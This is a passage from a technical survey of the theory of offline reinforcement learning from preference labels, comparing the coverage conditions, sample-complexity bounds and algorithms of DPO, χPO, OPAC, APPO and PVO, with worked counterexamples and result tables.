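− Σₘ log σ( T log[π(yₘ⁺)/π_ref(yₘ⁺)] − T log[π(yₘ⁻)/π_ref(yₘ⁻)] ),

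where each probability is conditional on the prompt.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves one positive and one negative result about DPO. The positive result assumes that π_ref gives every response a probability of at least 1/C. If the reward implied by the DPO policy has mean squared error e² on responses from π_ref, the shortfall is at most on the order of C · e. But C can't be smaller than the number of possible responses. For responses of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, that number is 10⁶⁰, so the bound has no practical use.

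The negative result uses three responses, and π_ref produces only the first two. A policy can match the true rewards of those two to within e and still give the third some probability. Its KL divergence from π_ref is then infinite, and because the objective subtracts this divergence, the policy's score is minus infinity.

This construction is less alarming if we measure only reward, because the leftover probability, 1 − exp(−e/T), goes to zero as the reward error e shrinks. With T = 0.1, it is 63% for e = 0.1 and 10% for e = 0.01. But the construction also assumes more accuracy than labels can provide. Labels determine only differences between implied rewards, so the leftover probability can be almost anything, as in the three-action example for CPL, and the loss of reward can be large. The same problem arises if π_ref produces the third response too rarely for it to appear in the data.

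Structure in the policy class can help when the data leave out some responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses have features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). If the reward is linear in these features, the third response's lead over the second equals the second's lead over the first, so comparing the first two is enough to find the best response, even if it is the third. The coverage condition then applies to the features rather than to individual responses.

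A weaker condition is enough for the approach that trains a reward model and then samples new responses from the policy during training. This approach takes more compute, but the samples allow a direct KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the fitted rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence stays below 2R′/T, and π_ref needs to cover only policies within that limit. Song and colleagues also added such a penalty to DPO, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4.

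The sampled penalty requires no new labels, and a language model can generate the responses with some computation. A robot would have to act in the real environment to produce such samples, so in offline control the penalty has the same problem as FREEHAND's Lagrangian relaxation.

### A stronger penalty for leaving the data

A limit on the KL divergence still allows some responses to be exponentially more likely under the policy than in the data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace it with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with

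C₁(π) = E[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

This is a coverage coefficient that averages the ratio instead of taking its maximum. It directly limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Suppose the fitted reward r̂ has a mean squared error of e² on responses from π_ref, after one removes any constant that the labels can't determine. Then, for every policy π and every T > 0,

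|V_r̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ e √C₁(π) ≤ T · C₁(π) + e²/(4T).

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the geometric mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their average. Subtracting T · C₁(π) from the predicted value therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, up to the last term, which is the same for every policy. This provides the pessimism the proof requires without a search over plausible rewards.

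The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z, where z = π/π_ref, with z + log z, and clips the difference between the two scores. The added z comes from the χ² penalty. The logarithm remains because it keeps every probability positive, which the method requires to express the reward through the policy.

The table shows both penalties applied to the fitted rewards in the example with actions A, B and C, when there are 10,000 comparisons of A and B. T is 1/3, which corresponds to IQL's β = 3.

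| Policy choice | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the fitted reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| KL penalty (also IQL's policy step) | 21% | 5% | 75% | −0.64 |
| χ² and KL penalty, as in χPO | 68% | 32% | 0.05% | 0.34 |

The penalty in χPO nearly eliminates C but also keeps B at 32%. Under the theory, T should shrink as the data grow, which moves the policy further toward A.

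The main theorem states that, for a suitable T, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≲ V_max e^(2r_max) · √( C₁(π⋆) log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, Π is the policy class and V_max limits the differences between implied rewards. The bound requires coverage of only π⋆ and assumes that Π contains the best policy for the penalized objective. The ideal T depends on C₁(π⋆), which is unknown. Using a default T replaces √C₁(π⋆) in the bound with the larger C₁(π⋆).

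Huang and colleagues also examined a simpler remedy, proposed by several groups in 2024, that adds an imitation loss to DPO. The single-policy guarantees for this method require a convex policy class, meaning that mixing the probabilities of any two policies gives another policy in the class. Neural networks of a fixed size don't have this property, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity.

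Later work has extended χPO to other kinds of data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds ratings to the pairwise labels and proves a single-policy bound for a version with the χ² penalty. *SquareχPO* (2025) handles labels with privacy noise or deliberate corruption, as well as preferences that don't follow any reward, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough for such preferences in general. The bound in *SquareχPO* requires the data to cover pairs that combine one particular good policy with every candidate policy. The bound also includes an error term that grows with the square root of the corrupted share of labels and doesn't shrink with more data.

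### Why these results don't cover random environments

These theorems about DPO and χPO concern a single decision per prompt. Treating a language model's whole response as one action loses little, even though the model produces it word by word, because each new state is just the old text plus the chosen word. In a control task, the next state may also depend on chance.

To see why this matters, let V(s) be the best achievable value from state s, including the KL penalty. The policy that achieves it satisfies

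T log[ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

Adding this up along a trajectory gives

T log[ π(τ) / π_ref(τ) ] = r(τ) − V(s₁) + Σ ( E[V(s′)] − V(s′) ),

where π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities. With deterministic transitions, the last sum is zero, and the policy's log-probabilities reveal the return up to a constant that depends only on the starting state. Jia and colleagues use this fact to prove a finite-sample bound for DPO in deterministic environments with many steps. Their bound requires all-policy coverage. With random transitions, the last sum measures luck, which DPO's formula leaves out.

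The omission can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose a safe action always returns 6, and a risky one returns 9 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5.4. A labeler who compares the outcomes under the Bradley–Terry model prefers the risky trajectory 57% of the time, because the labeler usually picks the higher return and each choice counts the same whether the difference is 3 points or 6.

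With T = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks both actions equally often, DPO trained on unlimited labels takes the risky action 95% of the time. The best policy for the KL-penalized objective takes it 0.25% of the time. χPO takes it 83% of the time, only a little better than DPO, because its penalty addresses poor coverage and both actions are common here. A bound for either method in random environments would therefore need a different assumption about the labels or a different loss.

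The two-stage method handles this task correctly. Its reward model learns what each outcome is worth, and the offline learner then averages over the outcomes of each action. CPL also avoids the problem if labelers follow the regret model, because regret already averages over the possible outcomes.

χPO is also harder to use over many steps, even in deterministic environments. With a KL penalty, the best trajectory probabilities are proportional to π_ref(τ) exp(r(τ)/T). The exponential of a sum is a product, so a Markov policy can produce these probabilities step by step. The corresponding formula for χPO doesn't factor this way. If the χ² penalty applies to whole trajectories, the best action can depend on how much reward the program has already collected. A Markov policy class then generally won't contain the policy that the theorem assumes it contains.

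### Inexact training

The bounds for these methods generally assume that training finds the best fit in the class, but gradient descent on a neural network may stop somewhere else. Small errors do not invalidate the statistical arguments. Zhu and colleagues note that if the fitted loss is within η of the minimum, their bound on the weights still holds with an extra term of η.

For FREEHAND's argument to give its usual rate, the fitted reward's total log-likelihood can be at most about 17.5 below that of the true reward, which is the slack for a million candidates and δ = 0.05. This allows an average gap of 0.0175 per label with 1,000 labels, but only 0.0000175 with a million. Nobody can check this condition directly, because the likelihood of the true reward is unknown.

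Large networks often satisfy the proof's assumption anyway, because they can fit the labels better than the true reward does. But the bound also depends on the size of the reward class R. If R can fit any set of labels on M = 1,000 pairs, it must contain at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ distinguishable rewards, so log|R| is at least 693. Then log|R|/M is at least about 0.7, and the bound gives no useful limit on the error.

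## Are whole-trajectory comparisons harder to learn from than step rewards?

With a reward at every step, a learner can see which actions were rewarded. A comparison of two trajectories depends only on their total rewards. Two theorems seem to contradict each other about how much this difference matters. Zhan and colleagues proved that a small per-step coverage coefficient C_st isn't enough to learn from comparisons, even when the return is a sum of step rewards. Jia and colleagues proved that it is enough, with a few extra factors of the horizon H in the bound.

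### Two tasks that no label can tell apart

The smallest case of Zhan and colleagues' counterexample has two steps, one state and two actions, a and b. In the first version of the task, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0 at both steps. The second version swaps these rewards. Half of the log comes from a demonstrator who always plays a and then b, and half from one who always plays b and then a. The last column of the table shows a different log, from a single policy that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose its action.

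| Trajectory | Return if a pays | Return if b pays | Share of log, two demonstrators | Share of log, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| b, a | 1 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| b, b | 0 | 2 | 0% | 25% |

Both demonstrators' trajectories return 1 in both versions, so every comparison between them is equally likely to favor either one. Exact returns wouldn't help either, but a log with step rewards would show which version is the true one after one episode.

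A policy's value is the average number of times it plays a in the first version, or b in the second. These two values always add up to 2, but the best policy for each version has a value of 2. A policy's two shortfalls therefore add up to 2, so it falls short by at least 1 in one of the versions. Pessimism can't fix this, because FREEHAND would choose a policy that plays a once on average, which does only as well as the data.

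Each action makes up half of the log at each step, so the per-step coefficient C_st is at most 2 for every policy, which satisfies even all-policy coverage. But the whole-trajectory coefficient C_tr is infinite, because neither of the two best trajectories appears in the log. Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends the example to every horizon of at least two steps and every C above 1. If the data only need to satisfy C_st ≤ C, every learner has an expected shortfall of at least the order of min(C − 1, 1) on some task, however many labels the learner has.

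### Why data from one Markov policy are different

At each step, the coin-tossing policy takes each action exactly as often as the two demonstrators do together, so its C_st is the same. But its log contains all four trajectories, and five-eighths of random pairs have different returns. A judge prefers (a, a) to (b, b) 88% of the time in the first version and 12% of the time in the second, so a modest number of labels is enough to tell which version is true.

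The coin-tossing policy is Markov, so its choices don't depend on how it reached a state. If two of its trajectories pass through the same state at the same step, it can also produce the two trajectories formed by swapping the parts after that state. If errors in a reward model cancel along the original trajectories, they generally won't cancel along the swapped ones. The exceptions are errors that cancel for every policy, which are harmless.

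Jia and colleagues turned this idea into the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma. Let g(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r⋆(s, a) be the reward model's error at one step, and let G be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. For two Markov policies π and μ, the lemma states that

E_π[G²] ≲ H³ · C_st · E_μ[G²],

where the subscripts show which policy generates the trajectories. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and reduced the power of H. They needed the result for an algorithm that trains language models to reason from a single reward at the end of each answer.

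A short derivation of a closely related inequality shows where the Markov property matters. If we treat g as a reward, the advantage A_h of the action at step h under μ measures how much that action changes the expected total error if μ chooses all later actions.

1. The reward model's error about π's lead over μ is E_π[G] − E_μ[G]. Switching from μ to π one step at a time shows that this equals the sum over h of E_π[A_h].
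2. By the definition of coverage, E_π[A_h²] is at most C_st · E_μ[A_h²].
3. Along trajectories from μ, the advantages at different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Their sum is at most the variance of G under μ.
4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality combines the H steps into

|E_π[G] − E_μ[G]| ≤ √( H · C_st · Var_μ(G) ).

If both trajectories in each labeled pair are drawn independently from μ, the mean squared error in predicted return differences, e², is twice Var_μ(G). The error in π's estimated lead is then at most e · √(H · C_st / 2).

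This also limits FREEHAND's coefficient C_r to √(H · C_st / 2). For step rewards and data from one Markov policy, the coverage factor in FREEHAND's bound therefore doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon if C_st stays fixed, although κ still can. With 25 coin tosses, the limit is 5 and the exact value is about 3.5. In the earlier example with a million candidate rewards, FREEHAND's bound requires about 280 million labels if we use the limit of 5, and about 370 trillion if we use √C_tr instead.

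The third step fails for the two demonstrators. Suppose a earns the reward but the reward model assigns it to b. The model's error is −1 whenever the program plays a and +1 whenever it plays b, so the error at each step has a variance of 1. But the demonstrators always follow one action with the other, so the errors cancel and G is always zero. The best policy plays a twice and has a total error of −2. The lemma would require the square of that error, 4, to be at most a multiple of zero. For the coin-tossing policy, the variances of the two steps do add up to 2.

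Jia and colleagues don't discuss this counterexample, so the reconciliation is an interpretation of the two proofs, though the text firmly supports it. Jia and colleagues define policies as Markov, and their proof uses this to treat the steps before a state as independent of the steps after it. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over stored trajectories. They concluded that per-step coverage would need additional assumptions, "such as on the reward structure," but the counterexample already has step rewards, and the conflict is resolved by assuming that the data come from a Markov policy.

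### When stored data are a mixture

Real logs often mix episodes from different policies. Several people may have operated the robot, or the log may be a replay buffer, which stores the episodes a learner produced while its policy was changing. Each policy may be Markov, but the mixture generally isn't, because earlier actions are evidence of which policy is acting.

Adding the demonstrator's identity to the state makes such data Markov, but it also exposes the gap in coverage. In the two-step example, the first demonstrator never plays a at the second step, so a policy that plays a twice has an infinite C_st in the enlarged state space. The data are then insufficient under both theorems.

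A mixture of policies does little harm if one of them covers the target policy by itself. If that policy is Markov and produced a share w of the trajectories, the variance of G over the whole log is at least w times its variance over that policy's trajectories. The guarantee still holds with roughly 1/w times as many labels. For example, if one such exploratory policy produced a tenth of the trajectories, the log would need about ten times as many labels as a log from that policy alone.

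Shorter comparisons can also help. A judge who sees only the first step of each trajectory in the example would favor a in one version and b in the other. Experiments usually compare short segments, so errors can cancel unnoticed only within a segment. The theorems in this section cover only comparisons of whole trajectories.

### From the lemma to preference bounds

Jia and colleagues' Theorem 4 is the general result behind the previous section's guarantee for plain maximum likelihood. It bounds the fitted reward model's average error in the difference between the returns of two trajectories, one drawn from a policy π and the other from a policy π′. With high probability, the bound holds for every pair of policies. It is the same as the earlier guarantee's bound on the shortfall, except that the coefficient C is now the larger of the per-step coefficients of π and π′.

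The proof joins the two trajectories into one episode of 2H steps and reverses the sign of the rewards in the second half. The difference between the two returns is then the return of a single episode, so the lemma applies. Choosing the learned policy and the best policy as π and π′ gives the earlier guarantee and its requirement of all-policy coverage.

Theorem 5 gives DPO a bound of the same form, with log|Π| in place of log|R|. It bounds the shortfall in the objective that subtracts T times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The reward implied by DPO's policy and the error in that reward are both sums over steps, as the lemma requires. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, a policy class that contains the best policy for the penalized objective, and coverage of every policy in the class.

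The theorem also assumes that log[π(τ)/π_ref(τ)] stays between −V_max/T and V_max/T for every policy in the class and every trajectory. This excludes deterministic policies unless the reference policy is deterministic too. With deterministic transitions, the assumption also limits C_tr to at most e^(V_max/T), so the theorem still requires some trajectory coverage. But for V_max = 6 and T = 0.1, that limit is about 10²⁶, and a bound that depends on C_st instead can be far smaller.

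Jia and colleagues add pessimism to get a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the best policy. They analyze a learner that observes the exact return of each trajectory, keeps every model of the rewards and dynamics that fits the data well, and picks the policy whose worst-case return across those models is highest. Its shortfall is on the order of √( H³ C_st log(|𝓜|/δ) / n ), where n is the number of trajectories, |𝓜| is the number of candidate models and C_st is computed for the best policy. Searching over the models is as hard as it is in FREEHAND.

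### The price of one label per trajectory

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measured more precisely how much harder learning becomes without step rewards. In their main setting, each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and each stored trajectory has one numerical label between 0 and H. The label may be noisy, but its average is the trajectory's return.

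Their algorithm, OPAC (outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic), improves a policy over K rounds. In each round, it evaluates the current policy π with a candidate value function f and the estimate

Σ_h average over the data of [ f(s_h, π) − f(s_h, a_h) ],

where f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions that π takes in s. If f is the true value function of π, this quantity equals V(π) − V(μ), apart from sampling error. It is the same lead over the behavior policy that FREEHAND uses. Each round has two steps:

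1. Choose f and a reward model r together to minimize the estimated lead plus two penalties. One penalty is the Bellman error of f under r, and the other is the squared error of r's predicted returns on the labels.
2. Multiply the probability of each action a in state s by exp(f(s, a)/η), where η controls the step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

The first step makes the algorithm pessimistic by looking for the smallest lead that is still roughly consistent with the data. The second moves the policy toward actions that look good even under that pessimistic estimate. At the end, OPAC picks one of the K policies at random for each episode. Whether the first step is feasible with neural networks is a separate question.

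Ren and Xie prove that, with at least as many rounds as trajectories, the shortfall is at most of the order of

H² · √( C_st / n ),

apart from logarithmic factors. An ε-optimal policy thus takes about H⁴ C_st / ε² trajectories, and C_st refers only to the best policy. The theorem assumes that the data come from one Markov policy and that the true reward lies in the class. The class of value functions must also satisfy Bellman completeness for every candidate reward, not only the true one, because OPAC computes Bellman errors under rewards it is still estimating.

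A lower bound shows that the factor H² is necessary. For large H and n ≥ 64H² trajectories, every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least the order of H²/√n on some task, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes at least the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. The hard tasks have deterministic transitions, one state per step, two actions and a C_st of at most 2, so the difficulty comes from the labels. With step rewards, the corresponding lower bound in earlier work is H³/ε² trajectories. By this comparison, replacing step rewards with a single label adds one factor of H to the required data, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies that data by 16 instead of 8.

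How much more data whole-trajectory labels require than step rewards depends on how noisy the labels can be. The theorem allows any label whose average equals the trajectory's return R, including one that equals H with probability R/H and 0 otherwise. If the labels were exact returns and the behavior policy chose actions at random, a learner could solve the hard tasks with little more than H trajectories. Each label would give a linear equation in H + 1 unknowns: a baseline return and the difference between the two actions at each step.

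The upper and lower bounds also don't match exactly. The hard tasks keep C_st at or below 2, so they don't show that the amount of data must grow in proportion to C_st. That requirement follows from an earlier lower bound for step rewards, which Jia and colleagues cite. The hidden logarithmic factors include the logarithms of the class sizes, which can grow with H. For example, a class with two possible rewards at each step contains 2^H reward functions, so the logarithm of its size is proportional to H.

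### What changes with preferences

For preferences, Ren and Xie replace the squared error on labels with the usual likelihood loss and leave the rest of OPAC unchanged. The shortfall is again on the order of H²√(C_st/n), where n now counts pairs, with extra constants that depend on the preference model. It is still enough for the data to cover the best policy. In Kang and Oh's 2025 bound, the number of labels grows with C_tr². For 25 coin tosses, C_tr² is about 10¹⁵, while C_st is 2.

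The additional constants can be very large. Ren and Xie assume that a judge prefers one trajectory to another with probability σ(γ(R − R′)), where R and R′ are the two returns and γ sets how decisive the judge is. Returns range from 0 to H, so the smallest slope of the sigmoid is about e^(−γH). For γ = 1 and 25 steps, one over that slope is about 70 billion. Constants that depend on this slope, such as κ, grow exponentially with the horizon, so the factor H² understates how much more data longer episodes require.

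The exponential factor disappears if γ shrinks like 1/H, so that, for example, a judge prefers the best trajectory to the worst only 73% of the time. The labels are then noisier, and the sample-complexity bound gains an extra power of H. Jia and colleagues regard the exponential dependence on the range of returns as a basic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, not a weakness of their proof.

Ren and Xie prove a lower bound for numerical labels but not for preferences. The bound doesn't carry over automatically, because a comparison can be more informative than a very noisy numerical label. Whether H² is the best possible factor for preferences therefore remains open.

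Total rewards can be much harder to learn from than step rewards, even when the learner can keep collecting data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the two almost equivalent when some fixed distribution of data would cover every policy well. But it constructs a family of tasks with a complexity parameter d in which learning takes about d²/ε² episodes with step rewards and a number exponential in d with total rewards. The standard analysis for those tasks relies on well-behaved Bellman errors, which a learner can't estimate without step rewards. The favorable results therefore require good coverage even when the learner collects its own data.

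### Rewards that depend on the whole trajectory

Even data from one Markov policy aren't enough if the return is not a sum of step rewards. Suppose the coin-tossing policy generates episodes of 25 steps. Every trajectory returns 1/2 except the one with 25 a's, which returns either 1 or 0. The learner has to see that trajectory in a comparison to know whether to play it, but it occurs only once in 34 million trajectories on average. C_st is still 2, but C_tr is 34 million, and C_tr determines how much data the learner needs.

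The lemma doesn't apply here because the reward model's error is no longer a sum over steps. Swapping the tails of two trajectories gives no information about the special trajectory, since its return is unrelated to the returns of its parts.

Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that, for rewards of this kind, if C_tr can be as large as C, every learner has an expected shortfall of at least the order of √((C − 1)/M) on some task when M is large. In their construction for C of at least 2, one trajectory makes up a share 1/C of the log and returns either 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x, while every other trajectory returns 1/2. Only pairs with exactly one copy of that trajectory are informative, and they make up less than 2/C of all pairs. The smaller x is, the more of these pairs the learner needs to tell which of the two returns the trajectory has. FREEHAND's upper bound depends on C_tr and M in nearly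 the same way as this lower bound, so its reliance on trajectory coverage is unavoidable for rewards on whole trajectories.

Including the whole history in the state and assigning the entire return to the last step restores the sum over steps. But the final state then identifies the trajectory, so C_st in the enlarged state space equals C_tr.

If the reward depends on only a few recent steps, the state needs to include only those. With coin tosses and a reward that depends on the last three actions, the coefficient rises from 2 to 8. The rewards in Preference Transformer can depend on all earlier steps of a segment, so the coefficient could double with each additional step the reward depends on.

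Language models have the same problem even when rewards are sums over steps, because their state is all the text so far. Two different beginnings never lead to the same state, so their tails can't be swapped. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, per-step coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage, and their DPO theorem offers little improvement for text. They expect larger gains in areas such as robotics, where many different histories can lead to the same state.

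## Can one method be both provable and practical?

FREEHAND scores every policy by the worst-case reward in a set, and nobody can search that set with neural networks. In 2025, Kang and Oh replaced the set with a penalty. Their algorithm, APPO (adversarial preference-based policy optimization), considers every reward in the class but penalizes each one more the further it is from the fitted reward r̂.

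### A penalty in place of a set

As before, S_r(π) is the lead of policy π over the behavior policy under the reward r. For a given π, APPO finds the reward that minimizes

S_r(π) + λ D(r),

where D(r) is the average, over pairs of trajectories from μ, of

| [r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)] − [r̂(τ⁰) − r̂(τ¹)] |.

The goal is to find a policy that has a large lead even under the reward least favorable to it. Learning therefore becomes a two-player game in which one player chooses the policy to maximize the lead and the other chooses the reward to minimize it.

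The three-action example with one lucky comparison shows how the penalty works. A makes up about half of the 20,002 logged actions. C, the worst action, appears only once but has the highest fitted reward. The table shows what happens when the reward of a policy's action drops by one point.

| Policy | Fall in the policy's lead | Rise in the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | about 1 | about λ/10,000 |
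| Always A | 1/2 | λ/2 |

Almost no pair in the data contains C, so lowering C's reward adds almost no penalty. For any λ below about 10,000, the least favorable reward function gives C the lowest reward the class allows. If λ is above 1, the penalty for lowering A's reward outweighs the gain, so A keeps its estimated lead of 0.25 over the data, and APPO chooses A.

If λ is below 1, the minimization can cancel A's lead too, and the learner can do no better than copy the data. If λ is above 10,000, the penalty prevents the minimization from correcting C's lucky score, so the method is no longer pessimistic.

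Kang and Oh also considered penalizing the loss of likelihood relative to r̂, which would be closer to FREEHAND. That loss grows with the square of a small deviation, so a small enough deviation adds almost no penalty and always lowers the total objective. Suppressing it would require raising the coefficient as the dataset grows. The absolute difference in D grows in proportion to the deviation even when the deviation is small, so a fixed λ is enough.

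### From rewards to value functions

Computing S_r(π) directly would require running π in the environment. APPO avoids this with the identity that OPAC also uses:

S_r(π) = Σ_h E_μ[ Q(s_h, π) − Q(s_h, a_h) ].

Here Q is the value function of π under r, and stored data are enough to estimate the sum. But Q depends on r, so a learner that searched over rewards would have to compute a new Q for each one.

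APPO searches over value functions instead, with the substitution from Inverse Preference Learning. Each function f stands for the reward that it implies, called the induced reward:

r_f(s, a) = f(s, a) − E[ f(s′, π) ].

The search for the least favorable reward then becomes a single minimization over f, and the result is also the value estimate that the policy update needs. The whole algorithm is:

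1. Fit the reward r̂ and the dynamics P̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Start with a policy that picks all actions equally often.
3. In each of T rounds, choose the f that minimizes the estimated lead plus λ D(r_f), using P̂ for the expectation in r_f.
4. After each such choice, make actions with a higher f more likely, with the same exponential update as in OPAC.
5. Return a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random.

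The main difference between the two algorithms is that OPAC refits the reward in every round and penalizes Bellman errors at single steps, while APPO fits the reward once and penalizes differences between whole trajectories.

### Why the game leads to a good policy

Let π_t and r_t be the policy and induced reward in round t, and let e be the root-mean-square error of r̂ on return differences in the data. The proof combines three inequalities.

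1. The fitted reward can't be far off on the best policy if the data cover it: S_{r⋆}(π⋆) ≤ S_r̂(π⋆) + √C_tr · e.
2. The same coverage limits how much r_t can lower the best policy's lead: S_r̂(π⋆) ≤ S_{r_t}(π⋆) + C_tr D(r_t). If λ is at least C_tr, one can replace C_tr D(r_t) with λ D(r_t).
3. The true reward was also a candidate in round t, and D(r⋆) is at most e. So S_{r_t}(π_t) + λ D(r_t) ≤ S_{r⋆}(π_t) + λe, apart from sampling error.

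Adding them up cancels the term λ D(r_t) and leaves

V(π⋆) − V(π_t) ≤ [ S_{r_t}(π⋆) − S_{r_t}(π_t) ] + (√C_tr + λ) e + sampling error.

The bracket measures how much better π⋆ does than π_t under the reward of round t. A standard result from online learning shows that, for any sequence of value functions, the exponential updates keep the bracket's average over T rounds below r_max H √(log|A| / 2T), where |A| is the number of actions and r_max is the largest return. No step requires the data to cover π_t, so single-policy coverage is enough.

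### What APPO's bound requires

Theorem 4.1 turns this argument into a finite-sample guarantee. With λ slightly above C_tr, and apart from a usually smaller term for errors in the dynamics, the shortfall is at most of the order of

C_tr κ √( H log(|R|/δ) / M ) + r_max H √( H T log(H|F|/δ) / N ) + r_max H √( log|A| / T ),

where |F| is the number of candidate value functions per step. The first term gives the requirement on labeled pairs quoted at the start, which grows like 1/ε².

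The number of unlabeled pairs needed grows like 1/ε⁴ because the algorithm runs for many rounds. Making the last term small takes a number of rounds, T, of about 1/ε². The policy in each round depends on all the value functions chosen before it, so the algorithm could produce up to |F|^T different policies, and the estimates must be accurate for all of them at once. The number of pairs this requires grows with the logarithm of |F|^T, which is proportional to T, so the usual requirement of 1/ε² is multiplied by another 1/ε².

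For example, the theorem requires about 62,000 rounds and 2.8 trillion unlabeled pairs for a problem with 25 steps, two actions, returns from 0 to 6, and a million candidate functions per step. This assumes δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5, and unspecified constants equal to 1.

Kang and Oh also analyze a version that can run its policies in the real environment. This version needs only about 1/ε² stored trajectories, but it collects about 1/ε² new ones in each of 1/ε² rounds, so the total is again about 1/ε⁴.

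The stated requirement on N is also too small. The objective multiplies D by λ, so the sampling error in D should be multiplied by λ too, but the lemma that bounds this error omits this factor. Including it multiplies the required N by about C_tr². The rate in ε stays the same, but the required number of unlabeled pairs then also depends on trajectory coverage. In the 25-step coin-tossing example, C_tr² is about 10¹⁵.

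### One fit instead of many rounds

PVO (preference-based value optimization), which Kang and Oh published in 2026, removes the rounds. It defines the induced reward with the best next action in place of the current policy's action:

r_f(s, a) = f(s, a) − E[ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ].

After fitting r̂ and P̂ as before, PVO chooses the f that minimizes the value alignment loss

Σ ( [r_f(τ⁰) − r_f(τ¹)] − [r̂(τ⁰) − r̂(τ¹)] )²,

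summed over the unlabeled pairs. This is the loss on summed Bellman errors described earlier, because r_f − r̂ at one step is the Bellman error of f under r̂. The output is the greedy policy π̂, which takes the action with the highest f in every state.

The proof is shorter than APPO's. By construction, π̂ is the best possible policy for the reward r_f, so π⋆ can't have a larger lead under r_f than π̂ has. It follows that

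V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ [ S_{r⋆}(π⋆) − S_{r_f}(π⋆) ] + [ S_{r_f}(π̂) − S_{r⋆}(π̂) ].

Each bracket is the error of r_f on one policy's lead. Let C_all be the largest ratio, over all f in the class and all greedy policies, between such an error and the root-mean-square error on pairs from the data. Then an ε-optimal policy takes about

M = C_all² κ² log(|R|/δ) / ε² and N = C_all² V_max² H² log(H|P||F|/δ) / ε²

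pairs, where V_max is the largest value that f can take, and |P| and |F| now count candidates for the whole episode. Since PVO chooses f only once, the proof needs accurate estimates for |F| functions instead of |F|^T policies, and both requirements grow like 1/ε².

In exchange, the data must cover the learned policy π̂, which could be any greedy policy, so the data must cover them all. With a flexible network, almost any policy is greedy for some f. The three-action example shows that this condition matters for the algorithm as well as the proof. The example has only one step, so fitting f copies r̂, and PVO picks C whenever C wins its only comparison, which happens 27% of the time. C_all is about 100 in this example, and its square roughly equals the number of comparisons.

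C_all can also be modest. If the data come from one Markov policy, the inequality behind the previous section's per-step results implies that C_all is at most √(H C_st / 2), with C_st taken over all greedy policies. For 25 coin tosses, this limit is 5. With the same settings as in the APPO calculation, PVO then requires about 1.6 billion unlabeled pairs instead of 2.8 trillion. But a task with many hard-to-reach states would have a much larger C_st for some greedy policy.

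Kang and Oh also use the squared loss in APPO's rounds. This algorithm needs data that covers only the best policy, but the number of unlabeled pairs it needs again grows as 1/ε⁴, with an added factor for coverage. They attribute this factor to the squared loss, although APPO's own bound would contain a similar factor if the missing λ were restored.

### Testing the loss on its own

In practice, PVO is IQL with the temporal-difference loss for Q replaced by value alignment on pairs of 25-step segments. Both programs use the same networks, expectile and advantage weight, so comparing them isolates the effect of the new loss fairly well.

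The table gives average success rates in percent over eight simulated robot-arm tasks. The replay data come from agents in training that had reached about 50% success, and the mixed data combine expert, random and noisy behavior. The last column gives results for a version of PVO that learns the dynamics, as the theorem assumes, instead of using the logged next state.

| Data and number of labels | IQL | PVO | PVO with learned dynamics |
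|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 500 | 53.9 | 66.2 | 64.1 |
| Replay, 1,000 | 58.8 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Mixed, 500 | 57.8 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Mixed, 1,000 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 71.2 |

The new loss adds between 5 and 12 points. Kang and Oh also measured an improvement with XQL and TD3+BC. XQL resembles IQL but estimates high values with a different kind of regression. TD3+BC trains a policy to maximize Q while staying close to the logged actions. The gain therefore doesn't depend on expectiles or on one way of extracting a policy.

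IQL and PVO may still differ in how much data each update uses. The paper lists a batch size of 256 for both. If this number counts segment pairs for PVO, each update of Q uses 12,800 logged steps instead of 256, and some of the gain could come from the larger batches.

### Four guarantees compared

| | FREEHAND | APPO | PVO | OPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies the data must cover | One good policy | One good policy | Every greedy policy | One good policy |
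| Coverage of rewards measured by | Errors over whole trajectories | Ratios for whole trajectories | Errors over whole trajectories | Ratios for single steps, with data from one Markov policy |
| Labeled pairs | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Unlabeled pairs | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² | None beyond the labeled pairs |
| Optimization | Worst case over sets of rewards and dynamics, for every policy | One minimization and one policy update per round | One least-squares fit | One minimax problem and one policy update per round |
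| Experiments | None | Robot-arm tasks | Robot-arm and locomotion tasks | None in the main text |

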